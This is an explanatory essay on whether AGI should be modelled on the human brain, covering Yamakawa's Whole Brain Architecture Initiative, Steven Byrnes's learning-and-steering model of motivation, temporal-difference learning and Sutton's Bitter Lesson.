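# Should AI be built to resemble the human brain, and would people understand one that is not?

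## What would it mean to build an AI like a brain, and why would anyone want to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, including work that nobody designed it for. Researchers disagree about how best to build it. One long-standing proposal is to model it on the human brain, because the brain is the only general intelligence anyone has been able to examine. Supporters usually present this approach as a shortcut. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher, gave another reason in the Future of Life Institute interview *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He said that even if superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field) arrives in the near future, people will find it "comparatively easy to communicate with AI designed to think like a human".

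The word "comparatively" implies a contrast with a machine built only to get the right answers. Yamakawa did not describe such a machine in the interview, but the claim is weak without the contrast. If people could talk just as easily with any sufficiently capable AI, ease of communication would be no reason to copy the brain.

### The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

Yamakawa came to AI from physics. In the 1980s the field was mostly symbolic, meaning that programmers represented the world in explicit symbols and wrote rules for manipulating them. He found this unconvincing, moved to neural networks, and wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to favor actions that lead to higher reward. He recalled in Dentsu-ho's *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?* (2015) that in the summer of 2013 he began to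 discuss with Yuji Ichisugi, of a national research institute, and Yutaka Matsuo, of the University of Tokyo, whether advances in deep learning and neuroscience had made a brain-like AI feasible. They started a study group that December. The internet company Dwango set up a laboratory under Yamakawa in 2014, and a nonprofit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), followed in August 2015. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) describes the nonprofit's purpose as supporting research towards AI with human-like cognitive abilities by studying the brain's entire architecture.

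The Initiative mostly encourages other people's research. Naoya Arakawa, who worked there, listed its activities in his conference slides, *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2019): seminars, hackathons, and a $4,000 prize for the most biologically plausible entry in a competition for animal-like software agents. The Initiative plans to join machine-learning modules in an arrangement taken from the brain's wiring. In 2017 its official target was AGI by around 2030. Yamakawa still chairs it, and he co-organised its third international workshop at the ICONIP 2025 conference. He also holds a post at the University of Tokyo and directs a Japanese AI alignment network.

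The longer version of the 2017 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), gives three reasons for the approach. The first is political, since a shared map of the brain would let many developers contribute to a single open platform, which would make it hard for any one company to own the result. The second is efficiency. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) later made this argument more precisely: there are too many ways of combining computational mechanisms to search through them all, there is no single theory of intelligence for choosing among them, and the brain is one combination that works. The third is affinity with humans, which includes the communication claim. Someone could accept the efficiency argument and reject the communication claim, or the reverse.

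### Five ways to resemble a brain

An AI can be like a brain in many ways. AGI projects all take their inspiration from human intelligence, as Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* observes, but they abstract it to different levels and so copy different aspects of it. It helps to separate five of these aspects when considering communication.

- Cells: the individual neurons, their connections and their chemistry.
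- Layout of parts: which regions there are, and which sends signals to which.
- Learning rules and rewards: how experience changes the system, and what the system comes to pursue.
- Representations: the patterns of internal activity by which a brain or a network encodes something, such as a face or the number seven.
- Behaviour: what an observer sees from outside.

Two systems can be alike at one level without being alike at another. A parrot can produce a human sentence, though its brain is very different from a human's. Identical twins who grow up in different countries have brains with much the same layout and learning rules, but they may not share a language.

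Whole brain emulation aims to resemble the brain at the level of cells, by simulating one particular brain in detail. If it worked, the simulation should resemble that brain at every other level too, including the person's memories and temper. Yamakawa thinks simulating the physical processes could well reproduce human-like intelligence one day, but neuroscientists cannot yet observe a whole brain's activity in enough detail, and they struggle to say what function the activity they can observe serves. Emulation has its own advocates and safety literature. In May 2024, the Foresight Institute gathered 60 experts in Berkeley to discuss whether emulation and related technologies could help align AGI with human values.

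Brain-like AI, by contrast, uses the main learning and decision-making principles of the human brain without copying its cells. The Initiative starts from the layout of the brain's parts, while Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a detailed model of such a system, starts from its learning rules and inborn drives. Designers must also decide how much detail to copy. Yamakawa argues that a plan at the scale of whole regions, such as the neocortex or the hippocampus, is too coarse to recreate what the brain does, and that modelling the metabolism inside each neuron makes the design complicated and computationally demanding. His smallest unit is a local population of neurons of the same type.

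A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, mostly written by people, and then to be useful. Its engineers did not base the arrangement of its parts on the brain, and its training is very different from how a child learns. It resembles people most obviously in its behaviour, because people wrote most of the text it learned to imitate. Researchers have to measure whether its internal representations also resemble human ones.

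Self-play systems learn by reinforcement while practising only with copies of themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go this way, starting with the rules and no human games. It learns from reward, roughly as the brain does, but it is still the clearest case of a pure problem-solver, a system built or trained only to reach correct or winning results, without a brain-based design or human examples to imitate.

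Symbolic AI, such as a logic program or a proof checker, manipulates explicit symbols by stated rules. Nothing in it corresponds to neurons, brain regions or drives. If distance from the brain determined how hard an AI is to communicate with, symbolic AI should be the hardest. Yamakawa's own earlier writing fits poorly with his later claim. Yamakawa (2016) wrote in *汎用性の創発を脳に学ぶために* ("Learning from the brain how generality emerges") that a symbol, like a word, has a particular meaning assigned to it, so people can use it for communication and programming. A distributed representation, the kind found in neural networks, is hard to use for communication because it spreads a concept over many numbers that have no outside meaning attached. Brains also spread concepts over many cells. So a person may be able to read the working of the least brain-like machine on the list line by line, but be unable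 to read that of the most brain-like one at all. People communicate with one another despite their distributed representations by using language, which is a system of symbols.

### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the case for a brain-like AI as one that people could talk to has four premises:

1. People will need to communicate with very capable AI.
2. Shared ways of thinking make communication easier.
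3. A brain-based design produces shared ways of thinking.
4. A pure problem-solver would lack them.

If all four hold, people have a reason to prefer a brain-like AI to a pure problem-solver, even where the problem-solver is quicker to build or better at its work. The 2017 interview contains the first three in some form. The fourth is a reconstruction of what the word "comparatively" implies.

Yamakawa illustrated the first premise with an AI that looks after children, which would have to understand how a child feels. Ichisugi (2021), in *報酬最大化原理にもとづく脳型ＡＧＩアーキテクチャの構想* ("A plan for a brain-type AGI architecture based on reward maximisation"), makes a more practical argument. He thinks humanity first needs an AGI that can do a job about as well as a person once a person has taught it how, and that solving problems beyond human reach can wait. Teaching takes a good deal of communication, and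 the need for it arises long before superintelligence. The premise is weaker for some other uses. A mathematician who wants only to know whether a theorem is true can run a machine's proof through a proof checker without ever conversing with the machine.

The second premise is plausible because people in ordinary life explain things faster to those who share their background. It is also the most theoretical of the four premises, since it depends on what makes one mind understandable to another.

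Yamakawa himself has given two reasons to doubt the third. He said in the same interview that an AI which does not acquire its knowledge the way a child does will not grow the way a human does. If so, an AI with a brain-based design could still turn out strange if it had the wrong upbringing. The second reason is more damaging because it concerns superintelligence, which was the subject of the 2017 claim. In the 2015 Dentsu-ho interview, he said he expected the first human-level AGI to resemble the human brain if his approach succeeded, but that the resemblance would not necessarily last once AI systems began designing their own successors. People who could talk to the first AGI might therefore be unable to talk to a superintelligence developed some generations later.

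The fourth premise could fail if solving the problems well would lead any good solver to the concepts that people use. A chess program that nobody taught about king safety may still need a similar concept to win. AI also doesn't have to be either brain-like or a pure problem-solver. LLMs are neither, and people already hold long conversations with them in ordinary language.

Premises 3 and 4 can fail separately. If pure problem-solvers are as alien as the argument requires, but a brain-based design doesn't reliably produce a human way of thinking, then copying the brain fails to deliver the benefit. If a brain-based design works as hoped, but pure problem-solvers also arrive at ways of thinking that people can share, then the benefit is real but isn't a reason to prefer the brain. Evidence that brain-like systems think like people therefore settles only half of the question, as does evidence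 that some game-playing program is baffling.

People inside the Initiative also had doubts about the central claim. One of Arakawa's slides on the motives for mimicking the brain lists two benefits under "Human-like", that people and machines would find it easier to understand each other and easier to communicate. Each is followed by a question mark in brackets. The reason given is that a similar "constitution" provides a common background. The other motive on the slide, that the brain could serve as common ground for developers who want to work together, has no question mark. Arakawa also warned that some humans are very bad and that humans can become mentally ill, and that a machine built to be like them might inherit both problems. He hoped that simulating such failings would teach people how to control them.

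### Three senses of "understand"

Part of the difficulty is that "communicate" and "understand" each have several meanings. In one sense, a rider understands a horse if she can predict when it will shy and can work with it all day, even though it can't explain its behavior. A taxpayer understands the return his accountant prepared if he can follow each line and see that the total is right, even if he could never have prepared it himself. And a customer in a phone shop fully understands the sales assistant only if she knows why he recommends the more expensive phone. She may have predicted the recommendation and found his reasons clear, but still not know that he earns a commission on it.

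Applied to AI, these kinds of understanding mean being able to predict and work with a machine, follow its results, and know what goes on inside it, including its goals. The childcare example fits none of them very well because it requires the machine to understand the child. A machine could be excellent at understanding people even if they couldn't understand it.

Yamakawa's more recent writing draws these distinctions more clearly and also changes the claim. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024) adopts the working premise that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes. *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* (2024) ("Human-brain-type AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity") assumes that superintelligences of many kinds will exist, including ones not modelled on the brain, and makes brain-like AGI the intermediary between them and people. The brain-like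 AGI would explain to people, in terms they can follow, how a superintelligence of another kind reasons and what such systems have concluded among themselves. It would also simulate human thought for those systems. Researchers could interpret the brain-like AGI's own states, such as pain or empathy, by matching its computations to activity in the human nervous system, an approach Yamakawa calls brain-based interpretability. The contrast he left implicit in 2017 is explicit here, since a superintelligence that people could readily understand would need no interpreter.

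His colleagues also describe the benefit as insight into the machine's workings. Tawatsuji, Omori and colleagues, including Arakawa and Yamakawa, titled an article *Brain-morphic Cognitive Model for Enhancing Interpretability and Achieving Trustworthy Agents*. The March 2026 issue of the Japanese AI society JSAI's journal, *Artificial Intelligence Vol.41 No.2*, has an article by Yamakawa and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji on the "enduring value" of AGI modelled on the human brain, whose subtitle includes the words "partial knowability".

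The bridge proposal no longer requires the most capable systems to resemble people, but it does require a brain-like system that can understand both people and a superintelligence. If people find a superintelligence hard to follow because it thinks differently from them, a machine that thinks as people do should have the same trouble. Yamakawa's brain-like AGI would have one advantage over a human reader, because he expects it to think at close to the speed of a superintelligence. That speed would help if the obstacle were the volume of reasoning, but it is less clear that it would help if the obstacle were unfamiliar concepts.

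## How would a brain-like AI work?

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so any description of one combines a theory of the brain with a plan for copying it. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist, gives the most developed account in his 225-page series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), which he was still revising in 2026. The series draws on a lot of neuroscience, but he presents its central model as his current belief and tells readers that "there is never a neuroscience consensus".

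### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they are useful before they learn anything. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026) estimates that over 90% of the human brain by volume initially produces signals no more useful to the person than random ones. Byrnes calls this the learning subsystem. It includes the cortex (the folded outer sheet that handles vision, planning and language, among other things), the striatum (a deeper structure that helps select actions) and the cerebellum (at the back of the head). Over a lifetime, the cortex builds a model of the world, a huge store of patterns that the brain uses to predict what it will see, hear and feel next.

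The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, makes up the steering subsystem. Genes fix most of its wiring, and it works from birth. It runs reflexes, releases hormones and supplies inborn drives such as hunger. It also trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards and other signals. Byrnes thinks a squirrel's cortex and a person's run roughly similar learning algorithms. The squirrel learns to bury nuts and the person learns to seek status because their steering subsystems reward different things.

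The steering subsystem also has its own senses. A mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The visual cortex could also learn to recognize birds, but genes could not wire the escape reflex to it, because which cortical cells respond to birds depends on what that mouse has seen. This problem is harder to solve when the brain has to reward something more abstract than escaping from a bird.

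### From a thought to an action

Byrnes describes decision-making as a loop in *Intro to brain like AGI safety 6 big picture of motivation* (last revised June 2026). For example, someone might be at a desk with a bag of candy in the drawer.

1. The Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex, settles on a thought, such as eating some candy now. Perception and knowledge limit what it can come up with. A person at a desk in Boston can't sincerely think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar.
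2. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, take their input from the activity in the cortex. Each predicts one signal in the steering subsystem: a sweet taste, say, or goosebumps, or tears. Together the predictions form a "scorecard" for the thought.
3. The scorecard goes to the steering subsystem. No inborn circuit represents candy, but there is an input for "sweet taste soon", and every thought, however novel, arrives in this same format.
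4. An inborn procedure combines the scorecard with information about pain, hunger and the like. It may make the person's mouth water. It also produces a single overall verdict on the thought, which Byrnes calls valence.
5. If the valence is very positive, the thought stays active, calls up further thoughts and begins to control the muscles, so the person reaches for the drawer. If it is very negative, the brain drops the thought and the Thought Generator produces another.
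6. The outcome trains both learned parts. The Thought Assessors adjust towards the signals that the steering subsystem actually sent, and the Thought Generator becomes more likely to produce thoughts with positive valence.

Byrnes thinks the brain mostly considers competing plans one at a time. Someone choosing between the gym and the café can't hold both thoughts at once, in his view, because each is a pattern across most of the cortex and the two would need the same cells. So the brain tries one, then the other, and keeps the better one. He cites recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, where activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, represented one route and then the other.

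This design is related to actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" proposes actions and a "critic" estimates how well they will turn out. The Thought Assessor that predicts valence acts as the critic. The learned model of the world lets the system assess plans it has never tried.

### How a cue comes to predict a sweet taste

The standard account of how a critic learns is temporal-difference learning, which works from this error:

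δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the present situation and s′ is the situation a moment later. V(s) is the learner's current estimate of the reward that will follow s, and V(s′) is its estimate for s′. The reward received in moving from s to s′ is r. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than the learner expected and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then corrects V(s) by adding a fraction α of the error.

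Suppose that a bell rings, candy appears a moment later, and a child eats it. The sweet taste is worth 1, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0. Nothing follows the taste, so the value after it is always 0. On the first trial, the child doesn't yet expect anything from the candy, so its appearance produces no error (δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0). The taste is unexpected, so δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and V(candy) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the child expects something good when the candy appears, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(bell) rises to 0.225.

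| Trial | Error when candy appears | Error at the taste | V(bell) afterwards | V(candy) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Eventually the child expects the taste and is surprised by the bell instead. If the child can't predict the bell, and so expects nothing just before it, the error when it rings is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If someone then takes the candy away, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. Adam Marblestone, a former research scientist on DeepMind's neuroscience team, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the activity of some dopamine neurons in the brain closely tracks errors like these.

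Byrnes thinks the brain uses a variant of the textbook rule. In the table, value moves back one step per trial, so the bell gains no value from the first candy. At a third of a second per step, linking a vacation to a plan made a month earlier would take about ten million repetitions. Byrnes proposes that a thought like "I'm getting lunch" stays active from when someone boards the bus until the first bite, so a predictor can connect it with the food after as little as one lunch.

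His predictors also predict the next value that the steering subsystem sets from its own evidence, whereas the textbook version predicts the sum of all future rewards. When someone goes upstairs for a sweater, the steering subsystem has no evidence of warmth during the climb, so it uses the critic's favorable estimate, and the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, inborn circuits detect the warmth and override the estimate. Ignoring discounting, the error is V(s′) − V(s) on the stairs and r − V(s) once the sweater is on.

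Inborn circuits can override the critic even before the outcome occurs. Suppose an animal has learned to expect something unpleasantly salty from a certain place, and later becomes short of salt. The critic still gives that place a low estimate, but a different Thought Assessor predicts the taste of salt. The inborn circuits that track the shortage can then override the critic, so the animal goes for the salt without relearning anything.

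### Rewarding something that has no label

An inborn reward for sweetness is easy to arrange because the brainstem receives taste signals directly. A reward for pleasing a friend is much harder. Each person's cortex has patterns for "friend" and "pleased", but they lie in different cells in different people and nothing marks them, so evolution couldn't have wired a reward to them in advance. Byrnes points out that a programmer who wanted an AGI to care about curing Alzheimer's disease would have the same problem. The concept would be somewhere inside an enormous unlabelled data structure, and early in training it might not be there at all. Marblestone treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world.

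Byrnes proposes that crude inborn detectors train the predictors. Marblestone used the example of a spider to explain this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Something small and dark that skitters towards the body sets off an inborn flinch. A predictor learns to anticipate the flinch and can use anything in the cortex, including the cells that respond to the word "spider". Hearing that there is a spider on your back is then enough to make you shudder, although no inborn circuit processes English.

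The friend example would work in a similar way. The steering subsystem can detect faces without learning to, and it may also detect some rough signs of friendliness. If it rewarded the sight of a smile, for example, a predictor would pick out the learned patterns that tend to come just before smiles, including the one for a friend being pleased. A letter saying that a friend loved her present could then trigger the reward without a face in sight. But flattery also makes people smile, so the mechanism doesn't guarantee that the predictor will respond to the friend's actual pleasure.

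Some work supports the idea that simple inborn cues can lead to abstract concepts. Marblestone's Asterisk essay describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a detector for one thing making another move. The infant uses this to learn what hands look like and then, with the help of an inborn face detector, to learn where people are looking. Songbirds show that a real brain's rewards can depend on something the animal has learned, and on the company it is in. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and as it practices, its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory. These error signals are suppressed when it sings to a mate. It is less clear how humans come to find friendship rewarding. Marblestone says that Byrnes's hypotheses about particular social instincts are not fully worked out, and he expects that testing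 them would require very large brain-mapping projects.

Byrnes extends the account to every human desire. He traces both a hunger striker's urge to eat and the striker's wish for freedom to the steering subsystem, though the striker may feel that the urge is a mere drive and the wish comes from reason. He argues that a chain of reasons must end at something that simply feels good or bad, and that a learning algorithm does not produce such feelings on its own. If DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero received a reward of zero for everything, it would act at random forever. Programmers would write the reward function for a brain-like AI, but what motives would develop from it is an open problem.

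### Marblestone's case for reward functions

Marblestone therefore thinks AI research has neglected training signals. Modern AI also depends on architectures and learning rules, but he thinks the field has substantially mastered those. Engineers like mathematically simple signals, such as how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Evolution may have produced a great many signals for different areas of the brain, which switch on at different stages of development. Together they would form a kind of curriculum, which could help explain how a child learns so much from so little data.

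He calls this a "personal hunch", and his evidence is indirect. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that detailed instructions evolved there while the cortex was left as a more generic learner, but those regions also run many separate reflexes and bodily functions, which alone could explain the finding. The evidence from fruit flies is more specific. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the fly's learning center, so even a very small brain seems to train different parts of itself with different signals.

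According to the headline on Patel's interview, the brain's secret is its reward functions, not its architecture. Marblestone himself is less definite. He suggests that any area of cortex may be able to predict any missing part of its input from any other part, whereas an LLM is built to predict only what comes next. That would be a difference in architecture or the learning rule, and he says nobody knows which learning rule the cortex uses.

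### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Both men assume that the cortex does little that is useful until it has learned something. Genes may still supply a lot of inborn structure, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between areas and the speed at which each area learns. Byrnes says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still count as learning from scratch. He rules out, apart from minor exceptions, any cortical circuit that does something useful for the animal before any learning.

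Many eminent researchers seem to disagree. Byrnes's survey of the field lists as likely opponents Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists, because they believe in inborn mental modules, and Joshua Tenenbaum, who belongs to a school of cognitive science that models thought as probabilistic programs. In a 2019 paper on what AI can learn from animal brains, the neuroscientist Tony Zador discusses learning and innateness for the brain as a whole, and so, according to Byrnes, he never considers that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in this respect. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with Byrnes, and Jeff Hawkins probably does too. Few neuroscientists put the question in this form. When Byrnes asked a veteran of the field for a state-of-the-art reference, the veteran suggested a book from 25 years earlier.

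On Byrnes's hypothesis, anything useful that a baby does without having learned it must come from the steering subsystem. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Experiments on newborns could test the hypothesis, but they are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether a newborn who sticks out her tongue at an adult doing the same is imitating him, since newborns also do this in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. And by three months, a baby has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, besides whatever she learned in the womb.

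Another argument is that similar cortical tissue handles vision, language and planning, and one general learning algorithm given different inputs would explain how. Byrnes can't see how inborn modules would explain it. But opinions differ on how uniform the cortex is, and its areas vary in their layers and connections.

Byrnes also argues from randomness in the brain's wiring. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection. If the mixing is random, later stages have to learn how to use the result. This argument seems stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex, since only some cortical areas have cells of this kind. His biggest source of confidence is that he has spent years trying to explain facts about psychology on the assumption that the cortex learns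 from scratch, and he keeps finding explanations that satisfy him, though readers who find them less satisfying have less reason to share his confidence.

The dispute affects what engineers would have to copy from the brain. If Byrnes is right, they need the learning algorithm and suitable drives, and the machine will learn its concepts from experience. If Pinker or Tenenbaum is closer to the truth, some of the concepts people share may be built into the cortex, and a machine with only a general learner would lack them unless engineers added them.

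### The wiring map as a specification

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which starts from the layout of the brain's parts, has said less about the brain's drives. In his 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa proposed using a map of the brain's wiring as the design diagram for hundreds of machine-learning modules, because general intelligence comes from many learned features acting together and is hard to divide into components by hand. He thought some of the parts already existed, since deep learning could partly explain about half of what the neocortex does and reinforcement learning corresponded to the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. For the sake of argument, he estimated that the work was one-third done.

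The Initiative's researchers now work from what they call a brain reference architecture. Taniguchi (2025) explained the method in *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots* at the Initiative's third international workshop. Researchers choose a region of the brain, collect what neuroscientists have found about it and organize the findings by function. They then define what the region does overall and assign a variable to each function. The result is a probabilistic generative model, which represents how hidden causes, such as a robot's position in a room, would produce the data its sensors receive. The program perceives by working backwards from the data to the most likely causes.

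Brain regions send signals to one another in loops, but the graph of a generative model can't contain loops. So the researchers sort the connections into those that generate predictions and those that infer causes, and they can redraw a loop as a link from one moment to the next. Software called Neuro-SERKET then joins modules that different people have built. For example, a module for images and a module for speech can exchange probabilities about what kind of object is present, and each revises its estimate using the other's.

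The clearest practical result comes from modelling the hippocampal formation, which helps mammals keep track of where they are. Akira Taniguchi, of Ritsumeikan University, published a model of it with Ayako Fukawa and Yamakawa in 2022, and a larger team applied a version to robot navigation in 2024. The robot located itself better than it did with conventional models, and recovered quickly from the "kidnapped robot problem", in which someone moves a robot to a new place without its sensors detecting the move. The system combined a learned world model with a standard mapping technique, so the gain may come as much from that combination as from imitating the hippocampus.

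In February 2025, Taniguchi, Yamakawa and four colleagues merged the reference data for the hippocampus with data for the amygdala, a region involved in fear. They intend to build a mobile robot that takes emotion into account when navigating, perhaps by avoiding places where something bad has happened. This would bring the Initiative closer to Byrnes's account, which centers on drives, but in 2025 they had only a specification and still needed a working model.

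The whole-brain system is further off. A 2019 prototype combined language, reinforcement learning and representation learning, but it followed the brain only at the level of rough regions. Taniguchi says the remaining work includes replacing older modules with newer kinds of neural network, connecting the models to robots in real time, and finding out whether the method scales. He also asks whether copying the brain is enough, or whether human-like intelligence needs a human-like body as well. Byrnes doubts that it needs a whole body, citing the acclaimed author and poet Christopher Nolan, who had quadriplegia all his life. He adds that if a body does matter, engineers could give the machine a virtual one.

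## Does general intelligence require a brain-like design?

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative has a robot that navigates with a model of the hippocampus, but it still has much left to build. How much this work matters for AGI depends on what the brain's example shows. A brain-like design might be enough to produce general intelligence. It might also be the way people are most likely to achieve it, or even the only way that can work.

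Almost nobody argues outright that general intelligence requires a brain-like design. Byrnes includes LLMs among the algorithms that could lead to AGI, along with a simulation of animal evolution, though he thinks the simulation might take an absurd amount of computing power. He expects brain-like AGI to come first, but he doesn't recommend building it. He thinks people may well build it anyway, and he wants them to know beforehand how to make it safe.

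### What the brain proves by existing

Humans developed language, science and a world economy without help from any other intelligent species. This proves that general intelligence is physically possible and that whatever the human brain does is enough to produce it. The proof would also apply to an accurate whole brain emulation. A brain-like AI leaves out most of the brain, so the proof applies to it only if its designers keep the parts that produce general intelligence.

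Byrnes thinks those parts are far simpler than the whole brain. Many programmers can train a network to recognize fish, but none can explain step by step how its 100 million learned numbers do it. Similarly, engineers could copy the brain's learning algorithm long before anyone understood what an adult brain has learned. They could also leave out whole parts, such as the brainstem circuit that coordinates the muscles used in vomiting, which no AGI needs. Byrnes mentions a man with no cerebellum who holds down a job, and people born without one hemisphere of the cortex.

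The medical cases don't show which features of the cortex an AI design could do without. Someone born without a hemisphere still has the other one, made of the same kind of tissue, so the case suggests only that half as much cortex can be enough.

It is also unclear whether general intelligence belongs to individual people or to societies. One person who grew up alone would invent very little, and the achievements in the existence proof are the work of billions of people over thousands of years. Byrnes accepts this, but answers that a billion brain-like AGIs exchanging ideas would also count as an AGI, just one that needs more chips. That seems right, but designers would then have to copy the ability to cooperate too, and nobody yet knows in detail how the brain's social drives work.

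The claim that a brain-like design is sufficient for general intelligence is still the best supported of the three, but it leaves open how long building such a system would take. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, though he says it could be more or less.

### Twenty watts and a billion seconds

People who think a brain-like design is the likeliest route to general intelligence usually start with the brain's efficiency. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so in thirty years it uses some 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in six months. It also learns from little data, at least for language. Someone who listened to speech nonstop for a billion seconds, at three words a second, would hear three billion words, while developers train large LLMs on trillions.

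A brain-like program would not necessarily share these advantages. Much of the energy saving may come from the brain's hardware, since neurons store and process information in the same place, while a computer uses a lot of its power to move data between memory and processor. A program that imitated the cortex on ordinary chips would still use that power. The comparison of words leaves out everything a child sees and touches, as well as the hundreds of millions of years evolution had to adjust the learner. So the brain shows that a very efficient learner can exist, but copying its design alone may not reproduce that efficiency.

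A planner from Graz University of Technology is a more concrete attempt. *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法* ("New AI model turns the brain's efficient working logic into an algorithm"), a 2026 article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that Wolfgang Maass and colleagues, including researchers at Italy's National Research Council, based it on three ideas from studies of the hippocampus. The planner builds a "cognitive map", which encodes how things relate to one another and which direction leads towards a goal. It generates possible futures partly at random, and it describes situations and plans in reusable pieces. It then evaluates the candidate actions and moves towards the goal step by step, so it can adapt to a change without retraining.

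The team tested it on navigating two-dimensional space, locating itself in an abstract space with more dimensions, and building and taking apart block structures. They say it uses far less energy than LLMs or conventional deep networks, and they hope it could run inside robots and cars, where power is limited. They present it as an alternative to LLMs for certain uses, not a replacement, and the work is at an early stage. All three tasks are planning problems with a well-defined goal. The result supports borrowing from the hippocampus for such problems, but it is far from showing that the same principles would scale up to general intelligence.

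### A shared blueprint and a best algorithm

Yamakawa's reasons for thinking the brain is the quicker route are more about how researchers work together. In a 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that researchers had proposed many architectures for AGI and found it increasingly difficult to combine their efforts. If they used the brain as the overall plan, teams could agree on the whole design before finishing any of the parts. He compared this to the Mercedes-Benz Patent-Motorwagen of 1886, which gave later engineers a frame to improve on.

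This is a sensible engineering argument, but any plan that enough people adopt will serve the same purpose. Since 2017 the transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, has become such a plan. Thousands of teams build on it, swap parts and publish improvements, and they didn't need a map of the brain to agree on it. Neuroscientists also disagree about what many brain regions do, so a team that takes one region from the map may first have to decide what that region is for.

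Byrnes has a different reason to expect AI to end up brain-like. He suggests that some tasks have one best algorithm, which anyone who works on them long enough will find. His example is the fast Fourier transform. A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a recorded chord, into the frequencies that make it up. Computing it directly for n samples takes about n² multiplications. The fast version repeatedly splits the samples in half, transforms the pieces, and combines the results, which reduces the work to about n log₂ n. For a million samples, that is around 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Carl Friedrich Gauss had found the method by 1805, and James Cooley and John Tukey found it again in 1965. Byrnes expects that aliens would use some version of it too. Perhaps evolution similarly found the one best algorithm for figuring things out and getting things done.

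He says that this is not a strong argument and that he only wants to raise the possibility. The Fourier transform is an exactly defined task, and the number of operations it takes can be counted, whereas general intelligence is a loose collection of tasks. Even a simple task like sorting a list has several good algorithms, each better in different circumstances. Evolution also had to work with cells that grow from an embryo and live on food, so its best algorithm may not be the best one for a data center. And if the argument were right, engineers would not need to study the brain, because they would eventually arrive at the same design without doing so.

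### The Bitter Lesson and the flapping of wings

The best-known argument against building ideas about how minds work into AI comes from Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of more computation eventually work best, by a large margin. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. If computing power stayed fixed, researchers could make progress only by adding human knowledge to their programs. Adding that knowledge often works for the length of a project, but much more computation soon becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it then performs better. One of his examples is chess, where the methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to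 build in a human understanding of the game.

Sutton's argument is compatible with brain-like AI. He objects to building in the contents of minds, such as simple ways of thinking about space or objects, because their complexity is endless. He wants programmers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things for themselves. Byrnes describes the cortex as a general learner that starts out knowing nothing useful, which could almost be an example of a meta-method. Sutton also helped develop temporal-difference learning, whose error signal some dopamine neurons closely track, so at least one of his general methods has a counterpart in the brain.

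The lesson counts more heavily against a design like the Initiative's, which specifies hundreds of modules and their connections, because this commits the programmer to one way of dividing up the work. Marblestone's many inborn reward signals are an intermediate case. They don't contain knowledge about the world, but someone has to work them out one by one, and a learner with enough computation might not need them. Sutton's argument is a generalization from past cases and concerns the long run, so a brain-based design could still reach AGI first and later lose its lead to something simpler.

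Opponents of copying the brain often point out that airplanes don't flap their wings. Byrnes replies that the Wright brothers copied soaring birds and left out the flapping. He thinks engineers who build a brain-like AI should be just as selective.

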